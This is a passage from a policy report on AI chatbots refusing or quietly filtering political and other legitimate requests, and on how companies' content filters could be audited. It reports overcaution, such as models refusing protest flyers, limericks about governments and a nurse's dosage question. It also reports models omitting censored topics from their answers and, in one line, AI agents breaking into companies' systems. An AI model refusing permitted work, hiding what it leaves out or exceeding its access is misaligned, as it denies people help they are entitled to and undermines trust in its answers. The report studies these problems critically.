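To account for this, the Oversight Board used a mixed model, a statistical method that lets each place, AI model and target have its own tendency towards refusals. It estimated that the odds of refusal are 8.6 times as high for restrictive places, with an interval of 2.75 to 27.1. This does not mean that refusals were 8.6 times as common. The estimate is higher than 3.2 because the method accounts for differences between AI models, instead of pooling those that refuse half of all requests with those that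 refuse none. The interval is much wider because there are only ten places. A common correction for such a small number would widen it further, to roughly 2.3 to 33, which still excludes 1, the value for no difference.

A cruder check also supports the Board. The New Humanitarian reported that China, Thailand, Cambodia and Saudi Arabia had the highest refusal rates, and the Board's report puts Taiwan fifth, which leaves Turkey sixth. Only two of the 252 ways to divide ten places into two groups of five would rank the restrictive group this high or higher, so a random division would do so less than 1% of the time.

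The ten places are not a representative sample. The Board chose restrictive places that feature prominently in debates about content moderation, and models may be especially careful about governments that are famous for punishing critics. The results might not hold for a repressive state that gets less attention. They also don't predict how another model would behave, since the gap ranged from zero to 43 percentage points across the models tested.

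The wording of the flyer request is a bigger problem for the Board's interpretation. The Oversight Board sent its requests from an internet address in Australia and warned that models might be less likely to help people in Brisbane protest against the Saudi government. But the request began "There is a protest in" and then named the place whose authorities the flyer would attack. Language models normally receive the text of a request but not the sender's address, so a model could reasonably treat the flyer as one for a protest in Riyadh, where its author might be arrested.

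Refusing to help that person may still be wrong, since people can decide for themselves what risks to take for a cause, but it is a different fault from refusing to help someone in Brisbane. The limerick request mentioned no protest, and most models refused it less often than the flyer. The Board's main figures combine the two requests. An auditor could test the Brisbane claim directly by sending the same flyer request with the protest set in Australia.

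### Filters, languages and causes

The Oversight Board switched off the extra content filters offered by Google and Microsoft, whose cloud services ran the models. This makes it easier to attribute the refusals to the models themselves, but it also means the study did not measure what people encounter in ordinary chatbot apps. The Board also told each model to follow the user's instructions exactly, which may have reduced refusals further.

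All the requests were in English, which prevents differences in language ability from distorting the comparison between countries but may hide some of the effect. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) describes a separate study that Hannah Waight and other researchers at American universities published in *Nature* in May. When they asked ChatGPT in English whether China is a democracy, it answered that China is not generally considered one, but when they asked in Chinese, it answered that this depends on the definition. The researchers think that state influence reaches American models through text in other languages, although they found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to shape chatbots' answers.

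Training data could therefore explain part of the Board's result without any government request. Later training that teaches a model to avoid danger and controversy could also explain part of it, as could a deliberate company policy. The contrast between Google's two models is evidence against a policy that all Google models must respect Thai law, because Gemini 3 Flash should then have refused at least some of the requests about the king. The Board suspects that weak associations in training data explain some of the differences and that later training explains the more consistent ones, but it cannot test this with its design.

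A single round of testing also cannot show whether the gap is growing or shrinking. The Board published its request templates, so anyone can rerun them on newer models, ideally alongside some unpublished prompts.

### Counting what models leave out

Two other audits looked for political filtering in answers that are not refusals. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1 to comment in Chinese on 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the researchers could compare its reasoning with its answers. R1 returned an error or a blank for only 12 topics (1.9%). For another 72 topics (11.1%), the reasoning mentioned key words from the request but the answer contained none of them, so counting only errors and blanks would have missed 72 of the 84 cases.

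The measure is crude, because an answer that discussed the topic in different words would look like an evasion. Qiu and colleagues also asked about 20 topics unrelated to China, such as global warming, and found no evasions. But if R1 evaded 11% of all topics, a set of 20 would still contain no evasions about one time in ten. A larger comparison group would have made it clearer that R1 evaded topics because they were political.

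DeepSeek's refusal rate on sensitive Chinese topics was 1.9% in this audit and about 31% in AI Watchman's. Both figures could be correct, because the tasks differed. This audit asked models to comment on censored topics, so they could change the subject instead of refusing. They had much less room to do that when AI Watchman asked them to repeat a Wikipedia page. Refusal rates from different audits are therefore comparable only if the tasks are similar.

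In a broader study, *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia to describe 2,371 political figures in each of the UN's six official languages that the model supported. Only 3.3% of the 156,486 answers were refusals. To find omissions, the researchers checked whether an answer left out something that most of the other models mentioned, such as an accusation of war crimes or a contribution to human rights. They found that filtering was generally aimed at the developer's home audience, and that most models either refused or omitted information, but rarely did both.

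The consensus of other models is a practical standard, but a fact that most of them suppress would never count as an omission. Noels and colleagues also tried to cover what the Board left out by running Gemini with its safety filters on, since people who use the app cannot turn them off. They had used a different version of Gemini to test it with the filters off, so any difference between the results might not come from the filters.

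### What the Board asked for

The Oversight Board wants AI companies to disclose government requests that affect what their models write and explain how they responded. They should do this at every stage from training to release, and regularly afterwards. The Board also wants them to publish a policy for demands that conflict with international human rights law, which gives political criticism strong protection. When a law, a company rule or government pressure has shaped an answer, companies should give the user a notice that names the restriction and the country behind it. The Board says companies should also check for human rights problems throughout development, including speech restrictions that a model has picked up by accident, and share what they know with businesses that build products with the model.

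The notices would be the hardest to deliver. Meta already tells people when it has removed a post because of a government request, a change that followed the Board's advice, but it can do so because it has a record of why it removed the post. A chatbot company has no such record if its model learned from millions of documents to be careful about the Thai king. Asking the model for a reason would not help, as the Board's own results show. Notices could work for rules that a company applies on purpose, especially through a separate classifier. Regular testing like the Board's is more likely to reveal learned habits.

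When a company feels it must obey a country's law restricting content, the Board points to a method that social media companies already use, which is to block the content only in that country. A chatbot that followed Thai law only for users in Thailand would still restrict legitimate criticism there, but not for users elsewhere.

### How companies and commentators responded

The companies have said little publicly. Tang, reporting for the Associated Press, emailed several of them on the day of publication and got no immediate reply. The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech* (2026) notes that the Board issues formal recommendations only to Meta. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* (2026) adds that no other company had publicly shown interest in working with the Board.

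Paolo Carozza, a co-chair of the Board, told Engadget that the results looked like "extended censorship by proxy". Nicolas Suzor, one of the members who led the study, writes more cautiously in *An Export We Don't Want* that inadequate checking by the companies, rather than deliberate censorship, could explain many of the effects. Suzor also calls for continuous assessment by independent experts. Suzor's account fits the evidence better, because censorship usually implies a censor and the study did not identify one.

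In *Chilling Political Dissent*, the legal commentator Clay Calvert (2026) welcomes the study and compares it favourably with a proposal from the US Federal Trade Commission. The Commission worries that AI companies secretly distort answers for ideological reasons, but its examples are mostly hypothetical. The Board, by contrast, had data, including a 45% refusal rate for criticism of China. Calvert does not discuss how few countries the data cover or where the flyer request placed the protest.

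Meta funds the Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust with separate trustees, and it also made Llama, one of the models in the test. The Board says that Meta had no role in the research and that Llama went through the same analysis as the other models. It also commissioned a review from an outside firm, Duco Advisors. The results do not seem to especially favor Meta, since Llama's gap of 30 points was the second largest of the eight in the table. Readers who still worry about a conflict of interest can rerun the requests, which is a better safeguard than the Board's assurances.

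The Board has since tried to find out whether governments are asking for changes. In *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change*, Board member Afia Asantewaa Asare-Kyei (2026) reports that the Board sent freedom of information requests to 16 agencies in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK, and that none supplied what it asked for. Twelve said they had no such information or no relevant policy. London's Metropolitan Police would not confirm or deny holding most of the requested information. India's Election Commission cited commercial confidentiality, a British ministry cited the cost, and a South African department never formally responded.

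Those answers could mean that pressure was kept secret or that there were no requests to disclose. They also reveal almost nothing about the gap in the Board's study, because the Board chose countries with workable freedom of information procedures, which tends to exclude the most repressive governments. Only one of those countries, the UK, was also among its ten test cases.

The companies' disclosures leave a similar gap. Asare-Kyei reports that Anthropic and OpenAI publish how many government requests they receive for users' prompts and the models' answers, and how often they comply. OpenAI also publishes its policy on requests to remove or restrict content. But a count of requests for user data would not show whether a government had asked a company to make its model criticize a king less.

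## Inspecting the company: access, frequency and legal duties

The Oversight Board found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would not make a protest flyer against the king of Thailand, but it could not find out whether anyone at Anthropic had chosen this behavior. The company's records might contain the answer, but outsiders rarely see such records because companies mostly choose what to show them. This is beginning to change. Illinois will require yearly independent audits of the largest AI developers from 2028, and six companies have told the White House that they will hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Both arrangements focus mainly on preventing severe harm, so an auditor could probably complete either without measuring how often a system blocks requests it should allow.

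### What records can show that answers cannot

A company's internal filter policy is usually the best place to start an inspection. Suppose a chatbot refuses to tell a nurse the maximum safe dose of a painkiller. An auditor working from outside can record a false block but cannot tell whether a classifier misread the question or correctly applied a rule against discussing doses. The company's instructions to its labellers and classifiers would show which happened, and therefore whether the company needs to improve the classifier or change the rule.

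A change log is a dated list of every change to a model, classifier, threshold or set of system instructions. With OpenAI's log for September 2025, Dai and colleagues could have checked whether the company changed anything before GPT-4.1 began refusing more pages on abortion. Reuters could have used xAI's log to check whether Grok had changed between the two batches of tests. Logs can have gaps, but auditors can look for them by comparing the log with the results of outside monitoring. If a monitor detects twelve lasting changes in a year and the log accounts for only nine, the auditor should ask about the other three.

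Error reports include users' complaints and the results of the company's own spot checks. They concern real requests, which no prompt panel can fully imitate, but they don't represent all errors equally, because a nurse who can't get an answer may well complain, while someone who gets help with a fraud will not. Complaints can also fall because users have given up. Auditors can use complaints to find cases worth investigating, but they need random samples to estimate error rates.

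Records of overrides show when managers set the company's rules aside. Suppose a company requires a classifier to catch 95% of a set of harmful requests before it goes live, but managers waived that rule for four of the last ten releases. No outside test would reveal those waivers. The reasons for them matter too, since a manager might waive the rule to replace a faulty classifier that is blocking half of all medical questions, or to meet a launch date.

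Staffing records help an auditor judge whether the company has the staff to do what its policy describes. If a company has two Thai-speaking reviewers for a million Thai conversations a day, people are checking almost none of the filter's decisions in Thai.

All of these records depend on what people wrote down, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview staff about how they make decisions in practice and to rerun a sample of the company's own tests. Auditors learn very little about the filter just by reading a policy, even if they find it sensible.

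### The company, the model and the application

*Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) divides auditing into three layers. A governance audit examines the company that makes the model, a model audit examines the model before release, and an application audit examines a product built with it.

In a governance audit, the auditor reviews how the company manages risk and maps who is responsible for what. The auditor also compiles a chronological record of the model's development, including its intended purpose, design choices, training data and tests. This requires access to the company's facilities, documents and staff, which is more access than the other two kinds of audit need. The full report normally goes to the company's management and directors, though regulators and businesses that use the model may get parts of it.

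A model audit covers characteristics that matter for many uses. Mökander and colleagues suggest at least performance, robustness to unexpected prompts, truthfulness, and how hard it is to extract private information from the training data. The auditor also reviews the training data. The auditor needs the same access to the model as its developer, but doesn't need access to the company's internal decision-making.

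In an application audit, the auditor first checks whether the product's purpose is legal and ethical and fits what the model's developer intended. The auditor then studies the product's effects on different groups of users, before launch and continually afterwards. Black-box access is often enough for this. Mökander and colleagues want governance and model audits to be mandatory for all developers of language models, and application audits to be used more selectively, with at least a summary of the results made public.

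Suppose users of a homework app complain that it blocks questions about viruses. An application audit could measure how often this happens and whether it affects some students more than others. A model audit could test whether the underlying model refuses the same questions without the app's instructions. A governance audit could find that the developer set a cautious threshold for biology and never told app makers about it. Mökander and colleagues insist that the results of each audit should inform the others, since a company that commissioned only one audit might fix the wrong thing.

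The scheme fits content filters imperfectly. Mökander and colleagues place the model audit after initial training but before anyone adapts the model for use. Training-data filters are in place by then, but developers usually add refusal training and safety classifiers later. Auditors would therefore have to examine most filters during the application audit, where they have the least access. The scheme also assumes that one company makes the model and others build products with it, whereas OpenAI makes both GPT-5 and ChatGPT. An auditor of such a company would do better to examine the filters at all three layers at once.

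Mökander and colleagues acknowledge that concepts like truthfulness and toxicity are hard to measure. Even an auditor with perfect access would need someone to decide what the filter should do.

### How much confidence each level of access can buy

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal by Brundage and colleagues, covers in more detail what an auditor may conclude from a given amount of access. It describes four AI Assurance Levels. The researchers call the cost estimates in the table very uncertain.

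| Level | Duration | Main access | Estimated cost | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a system through an API, classifiers switched on or off, some internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Samples of logs, the system without any safeguards, decision records, past incidents, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud |
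| 3, high | Several years | All models and training data, internal communications about safety, any relevant employee | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of evading detection |

The ability to switch the classifiers off is the most valuable part of level 1 access, the lowest level, for a filter audit. Suppose a chatbot refuses 40 of 1,000 harmless requests, and still refuses 12 of those 40 with the classifiers off. The other 28 refusals depended on the classifiers. An auditor with level 1 access could separate these two kinds of refusal in an afternoon, which AI Watchman could not do in months of operation.

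Level 2 adds a check that the audited system is the one people use, since a company could give auditors a version with different settings. It also gives auditors enough internal evidence to notice if the company published only its most flattering test results. They still assume at this level that the company is not actively deceiving them. Level 3 auditors do not assume this and can examine any area that worries them.

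In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that level 1 was already achievable and that level 2 could be ready by mid-2026. They thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, but only with large investments. They recommended level 1 as a minimum for all developers of frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems within a year of the best available, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

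They also explain how an accurate audit can mislead people about a company. An auditor may examine the company's best-known chatbot while a version for business customers has weaker filters. A filter may let through two conversations that each look harmless but together give someone the steps of an attack. A company may guard its chatbot well but leave the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, exposed to thieves, who could then run the model without classifiers. The researchers therefore want auditors to look at the whole company.

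The proposal deals much better with harmful content that a filter misses than with acceptable content that it wrongly blocks. It directs auditors to examine misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. A filter that stops too many students from learning about viruses does not fit easily into any of these categories. An auditor could add false blocks to the list without extra access, but would have to decide to do so before the audit began.

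### Who audits, and who updates the rules

Deep access makes auditor independence more important, because outsiders usually cannot check what the auditor saw. Brundage and colleagues would bar a lead auditor from directly holding shares in the audited company and require other team members to disclose theirs. Payment must never depend on the audit's result, and audit firms should not sell consulting to the companies they audit. People should also wait before moving between an AI company and an audit firm.

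An auditor may still go easy on a company in the hope of being hired again. In other industries, rules often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. The researchers doubt that specialist AI auditors could stay below those limits, since there are so few leading developers. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, so they have relevant experience but also an interest in more audits taking place.

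Even an independent auditor needs up-to-date rules. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that fixed standards for auditing AI can be harmful, because a company can pass an outdated test and advertise the result. They point out that in less than a year ChatGPT moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and became able to read and generate images. In early 2023, programs such as AutoGPT began using several copies of a language model to carry out multi-step plans, a use that nobody had tested for when auditing the model alone. Fixed tests can also leak to the companies that have to pass them.

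Manheim and colleagues therefore propose a standing board that would keep revising how auditors work. They distinguish this from setting standards for AI itself. A standard for AI might limit how often a chatbot can give dangerous chemistry advice, while an audit standard would govern how to measure that. For content filters, the board could require auditors to report misses and false blocks together, specify how to count requests handed to a weaker model, and update that rule when companies introduce new kinds of partial answers.

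The board would also have auditors examine how a company builds its models, since some faults are very hard to detect in the finished product. For example, tampering with training data can leave no obvious sign in the model's behaviour. Manheim and colleagues compare this auditing with pharmaceuticals and nuclear power, where inspectors oversee the whole process. They also want the public and others affected by AI to be involved continually, and more attention to whether employees feel responsible for safety.

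Their evidence comes mostly from such comparisons, so it is a good reason to try a board but cannot show that one would keep up with AI. Brundage and colleagues want a body with stronger powers, modelled on the one the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal to oversee auditors of public companies. The new body could inspect audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It could also give a second auditor the same access to see whether both reach the same conclusion, which would be a good test of audits that the public cannot check. Many of its board members would come from outside both AI and auditing, to make it harder for the industry to control the body.

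### Keeping findings current between audits

Brundage and colleagues match the frequency of checks to how quickly the thing being checked changes. Management structures and safety culture change slowly, so a thorough review once or twice a year may be enough. A new model or a serious incident should trigger its own review. For settings that can change any day, including filter thresholds and the choice of safety classifier, they want automated monitoring that alerts the auditor.

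Another proposal is that audit findings should expire. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and would lapse or be downgraded when one of them changed materially. Companies would notify auditors before making planned changes. Information security and aviation already have versions of this, but AI companies may update their systems far more often, and there is no agreed threshold for a material change.

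If each of Anthropic's three changes to Claude Fable 5's filters in the summer of 2026 had ended an audit certificate, for example, the auditor would have had to renew it three times in two months. But if classifier changes did not end a certificate, it would have stayed in force even after Anthropic replaced the biology classifier.

A prompt panel is a practical way to set the limit. The certificate could lapse if the miss rate or the false-block rate on the panel rose by more than an agreed amount, whatever the cause. Small repairs would go ahead without a new audit, while an unannounced change with large effects would trigger one even if the company had not considered it important. The auditor would still need the change log, because the panel may not reveal a new rule on a subject it does not cover.

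### What companies had promised by late 2025

After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks describing how they plan to manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these documents on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%.

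G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, scored highest on external audits, with 90%. It promised "annual external audits to verify compliance with the Framework". Anthropic scored 75% for promising an outside review about once a year, but it limited the review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had tested a classifier on schedule without checking whether the classifier worked.

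OpenAI scored 50%. It promised outside checks of its security controls and outside attempts to break its safeguards, but it did not promise an audit of whether it followed its framework. Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored 25% for tests of its computer security and other adversarial testing. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI each scored 10% because they mentioned outside expertise but did not commit to an audit.

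All twelve companies scored zero for promising to let external evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. A company could therefore keep every promise in its framework and still suppress an unfavourable report. Seven of the twelve also scored zero on internal audit.

These scores measure what companies wrote, and companies may do more or less in practice. Stelling and colleagues also had to judge how well vague wording met each criterion, so small differences between scores mean little. They found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without publishing a log of changes or a justification. An auditor who checks a company against its own framework should therefore save a copy of the version in force at the time of the audit.

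Google, Meta and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, were among the six companies that agreed in December 2026 to hire external auditors. This is a clearer commitment than any the researchers found in the three companies' frameworks of late 2025, but it does not guarantee that the auditors can publish their findings.

### Laws about safety

The Illinois law goes furthest. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duty to have annual audits begins a year later. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the duty applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

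The law also sets rules on what auditors may see, how long companies must keep the results and what they must publish, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Each large developer must publish a framework on catastrophic risks, update it every year, and publish a report before releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model. A filter that stops people from making biological weapons clearly belongs in such an audit, but one that refuses harmless political poems probably does not. It is unclear whether replacing a safety classifier would count as a substantial modification.

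California and New York have similar laws but don't require the annual audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, though Stelling and colleagues observe that it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company may be safer from such fines if its promises are vague, which would discourage precise commitments.

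The main federal arrangement is the accord that President Trump and six companies signed in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

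The companies and the administration agreed on the accord's first deadlines on December 3. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for their technical controls, and they will aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance. But Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

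Under these deadlines, the auditors may start work a month before there is a standard to audit against, and the companies will write that standard themselves. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Preventing such access is a sensible priority after a year in which AI agents broke into real companies' systems, but it has little to do with which questions a chatbot answers.

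The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice gives them one way to comply. Companies that sign the code must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. They must also have independent outsiders evaluate their models, including after release, if they can find qualified evaluators. Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

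### Laws about content

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to a duty to audit content filters. It applies mainly to online platforms and search engines, and those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks, among other things, how the company assesses and reduces the risks its service creates. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to freedom of expression, so the law covers both content that filters miss and content they wrongly block.

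OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 120 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to September 2025. That is far above the threshold, but the main obligations apply only four months after the European Commission formally designates the service. The Commission had not yet decided whether to do so when OpenAI published the figure. The figure also covers only search, and an audit of search might leave out a refusal to write a poem.

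The United States has no comparable duty. The Federal Trade Commission's 2026 proposal on secret ideological distortion would be hard for outside auditors to apply. They could find that a model answers differently about two political parties, but they would almost certainly need internal records to prove that the company caused the difference secretly and on purpose. The federal policy on "ideologically neutral" models covers only models the government buys.

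A company could therefore pass every safety audit now planned in the United States while its chatbot refused a third of all requests to criticise certain governments. Lawmakers may be right to start with catastrophic risks, which are worse than false blocks. But the same auditors will have access to the classifiers and the logs, so they could also count false blocks at fairly little extra cost.

### How compulsory yearly audits have worked

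New York City began enforcing one of the first compulsory algorithm audits in July 2023. Employers who use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check the tools every year for racial and gender bias, publish the results and notify applicants. The main measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8, a common warning threshold in American discrimination cases.

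For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants. They found only 18 reports and 13 notices, less than 5% of employers in each case. The law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no report therefore cannot tell whether an employer is breaking the law or doesn't use such a tool.

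Nearly all published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a bad result had a strong reason to decide that its tool fell outside the law. The published reports are therefore a poor guide to hiring tools in general.

The city did little to find the missing audits. The New York State Comptroller reviewed its enforcement in December 2025 and reported that the responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. The comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, and 75% of the calls did not reach the right department. The department had checked 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

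Illinois has avoided the worst of this problem by using revenue to help decide who needs an audit, since a company can't easily disguise revenue above $500 million. But companies could still interpret the scope of the audit narrowly. A regulator could limit this by publishing a list of the companies and products that need an audit, which would make missing reports easy to notice.

Companies have at least published audits under the Digital Services Act, because the European Commission names the services that must be audited. The first reports came out in late November 2024 and covered a period that began in August 2023, so some of the evidence was more than a year old. Evidence that old is tolerable for auditing a complaints procedure, but a filter could have changed many times by then.

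The overall opinions are also hard to compare. The auditor rates compliance with each duty as positive, positive with comments or negative, and a single negative makes the overall opinion negative. A platform with one minor failing can therefore receive the same overall opinion as one with twenty serious failings, and readers need to read the long reports to tell them apart.

Before the audits began, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt also warned in *Taming the Few* (2021) that auditors chosen and paid by the platforms could become too dependent on them. The law as adopted forbids payment that depends on the result and requires a change of auditor after ten years, but the company still chooses and pays the auditor.

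X's experience suggests that yearly audits can miss important problems. The law requires auditors to check how a platform assesses its risks, but X's published assessments left out Grok. The Reuters reporters revealed more about Grok's filters in a few weeks than those assessments had in three years. The audits may have improved other practices at X, such as record-keeping, but nobody can measure any improvement without a comparison group.

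### The case against heavy audits

Cost is the most obvious objection. A level 2 audit, at $1 million or more, could be too expensive for a small developer, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some startups might abandon products as a result. For a company just above the Illinois threshold, however, $1 million is 0.2% of yearly revenue. The shortage of auditors may limit audits more than money does. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the organisations dedicated to evaluating the safety of frontier AI, including government institutes, employ only a few hundred people in total. If many governments demanded audits at once, auditors might rush the work, so it makes sense to begin with the largest companies.

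Secrecy is a more serious concern. An auditor with access to model weights or to a classifier's weaknesses becomes a target for spies and thieves, and a full account of what a filter misses would help people get past it. But companies already share secrets with financial auditors and possible buyers, often by letting a small team read documents on monitored devices at the company's office. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI, with a full report for the board and a summary for the public. The auditor would have to attest that the summary was fair.

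The auditor also needs to keep its test prompts secret, because a company that sees them can train its filter to pass. Secure software can let an auditor run tests without either side seeing the other's material. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that no customers use.

Critics also worry that audits will come to check only formal compliance. New York's experience supports this worry, and so does Anthropic's limit on what its yearly reviewers may assess. When a number becomes a target, companies tend to improve it in the easiest way. For example, a company that had to keep its refusal rate below 2% could replace refusals with vague answers. Brundage and colleagues reply that standards should state general goals and leave auditors free to choose their tests and follow up on anything suspicious. This would help, but it would also make audits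 harder to compare and give companies a reason to look for a lenient auditor.

That temptation is strongest when the company pays. Brundage and colleagues cite the financial audits before the 2008 crisis, which in their view had become "rubber stamping". They suggest that insurers could pay instead, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, or that regulators could pay from a fund that the whole industry pays into. They admit there is little evidence on how well these alternatives work, and they recommend research instead of a particular model. They wanted progress by the end of 2026, but the accord and the Illinois law leave the company to hire its own auditor.

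Independent testing is a cheap check on auditors whom companies pay. If an auditor reported a false-block rate of 1% and outside researchers kept finding 5%, the auditor would need to explain the difference. But researchers who do this testing can lose their accounts or face legal threats for breaking a company's terms of use, so Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for those who test in good faith and report faults responsibly. Companies could promise this protection without waiting for a new law.

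## What an ethics review board should assess

Once an audit has measured how often a filter blocks legitimate requests, an ethics review board can judge whether that rate is acceptable. Institutional review boards (IRBs), the boards most researchers know, are a poor model for this work. A newer board at Stanford University is a better model because it considers how AI research could affect society. Human rights law provides a test for the rules a filter enforces.

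### Why an IRB does not fill the role

An IRB checks that a study's risks to its subjects are reasonable, that the researchers choose subjects fairly and that the subjects consent. An engineer who changes a classifier's threshold has no subjects, so an IRB would have nothing to review. Some research on filters needs IRB approval, such as a study that interviews people about questions a chatbot refused to answer.

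In that study, though, the IRB would consider the interviewees but not the millions of other people who use the chatbot. Under the Common Rule, the main US regulation on human research, an IRB must not consider the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained" in a study, such as effects on public policy (US Department of Health and Human Services, *Unofficial Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text*, 2018). If a university team built a classifier from volunteers' labels of political jokes, the IRB could ask whether the jokes might upset the volunteers, but not whether the classifier would silence satire.

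Some IRBs consider risks to people other than the research subjects. SACHRP, a committee that advises the health department, recommends in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* that IRBs also reduce research risks to other living people. This could protect someone whose private details appear in a conversation that a volunteer shares with researchers. It would not cover harm from the classifier once a company starts using it.

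Researchers can also come to assume that the IRB's questions cover every ethical issue. David Magnus, a bioethicist who helped found the Stanford board, gives an example in the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*. A team developing wearable robots had thought carefully about the safety of its research participants, but not at all about the privacy of people who would later wear the robots outside the laboratory.

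### Stanford's review of harm to society

Stanford set up its Ethics and Society Review (ESR) in 2020 to cover what IRBs leave out. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) explains that the university's AI institute does not release a grant until the researchers have completed the ESR. Most AI research at Stanford goes ahead without IRB review, but researchers often need funding, so the requirement reaches people who would never volunteer for an ethics discussion.

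Applicants write a statement, often about a page long, on how their project could harm society, groups within it and the rest of the world, and how they will reduce that harm. The institute first chooses the proposals it wants to fund. At least two panel members then read each proposal, one from the project's broad field and one with a different perspective. They score their concern from 1 to 5 and meet to discuss the most worrying cases. The panel can approve a proposal, ask for changes or advise against funding, but the institute makes the final decision.

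In its first year the panel reviewed 41 AI proposals. It sent back all six large ones and ten of the 35 small ones, three of them more than once. It eventually supported all 41.

For the small proposals, panel members most often raised new concerns about harm to particular groups (11 proposals), followed by misuse (8) and the need to involve a wider range of people in the design (8). The researchers' statements most often discussed unrepresentative data (18), and 14 raised matters for an IRB. For 26 of the 35 proposals, the panel identified at least one risk that the researchers had not mentioned.

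One large proposal was for AI tutors. The panel pointed out that a tutor rewarded for keeping students engaged might concentrate on the ones who were easiest to keep and neglect poorer students, who drop out more often. The researchers promised to test the system with diverse groups and to work with experts on equity in education. Similarly, engineers can lower a content filter's average error rate while it gets worse for speakers of a rare language.

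Other promises were weaker. A team working on sensors that detect stress at work recognised that oppressive employers might misuse them. After several exchanges with the panel, the team agreed to explain the importance of its privacy features in every paper about the project. The panel accepted this, but a company that copied the sensor could leave those features out.

In a survey of the small projects, 58% of respondents felt that the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again, though some only if required. Twenty of the 26 respondents agreed at least somewhat that the panel should be able to reject an especially problematic proposal.

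The interview responses were more mixed. Of 16 researchers, four could name something specific they had changed, including one who was considering rebuilding the whole project around privacy. Six expected the review to affect work that had barely started, and five thought it had changed nothing. Several wanted more guidance, and some complained that the panel listed problems without saying how serious it thought they were. One researcher found the last round of questions "a little bit like busy work".

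These answers show that researchers will tolerate such a review, but not that it prevents harm. Bernstein and colleagues did not ask about views beforehand and had no comparison group. Researchers on 12 of the 35 small projects did not answer the survey, and a few of those interviewed had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review. Everyone surveyed had won the panel's support. A stronger study would give the panel's comments to a random half of the applicants, then ask outside experts to judge all the final designs without knowing which had received comments.

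By November 2024 the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to a letter from Stanford HAI (2024) to the National Science Foundation, a US government funder. The three most common concerns were bias (80% of the institute's projects), deliberate misuse (61%) and worsening inequality (60%), all of which are relevant to filters. These figures describe what people discussed rather than harm that occurred, and the letter's writers, who include the ESR's founders, were recommending similar reviews to the foundation.

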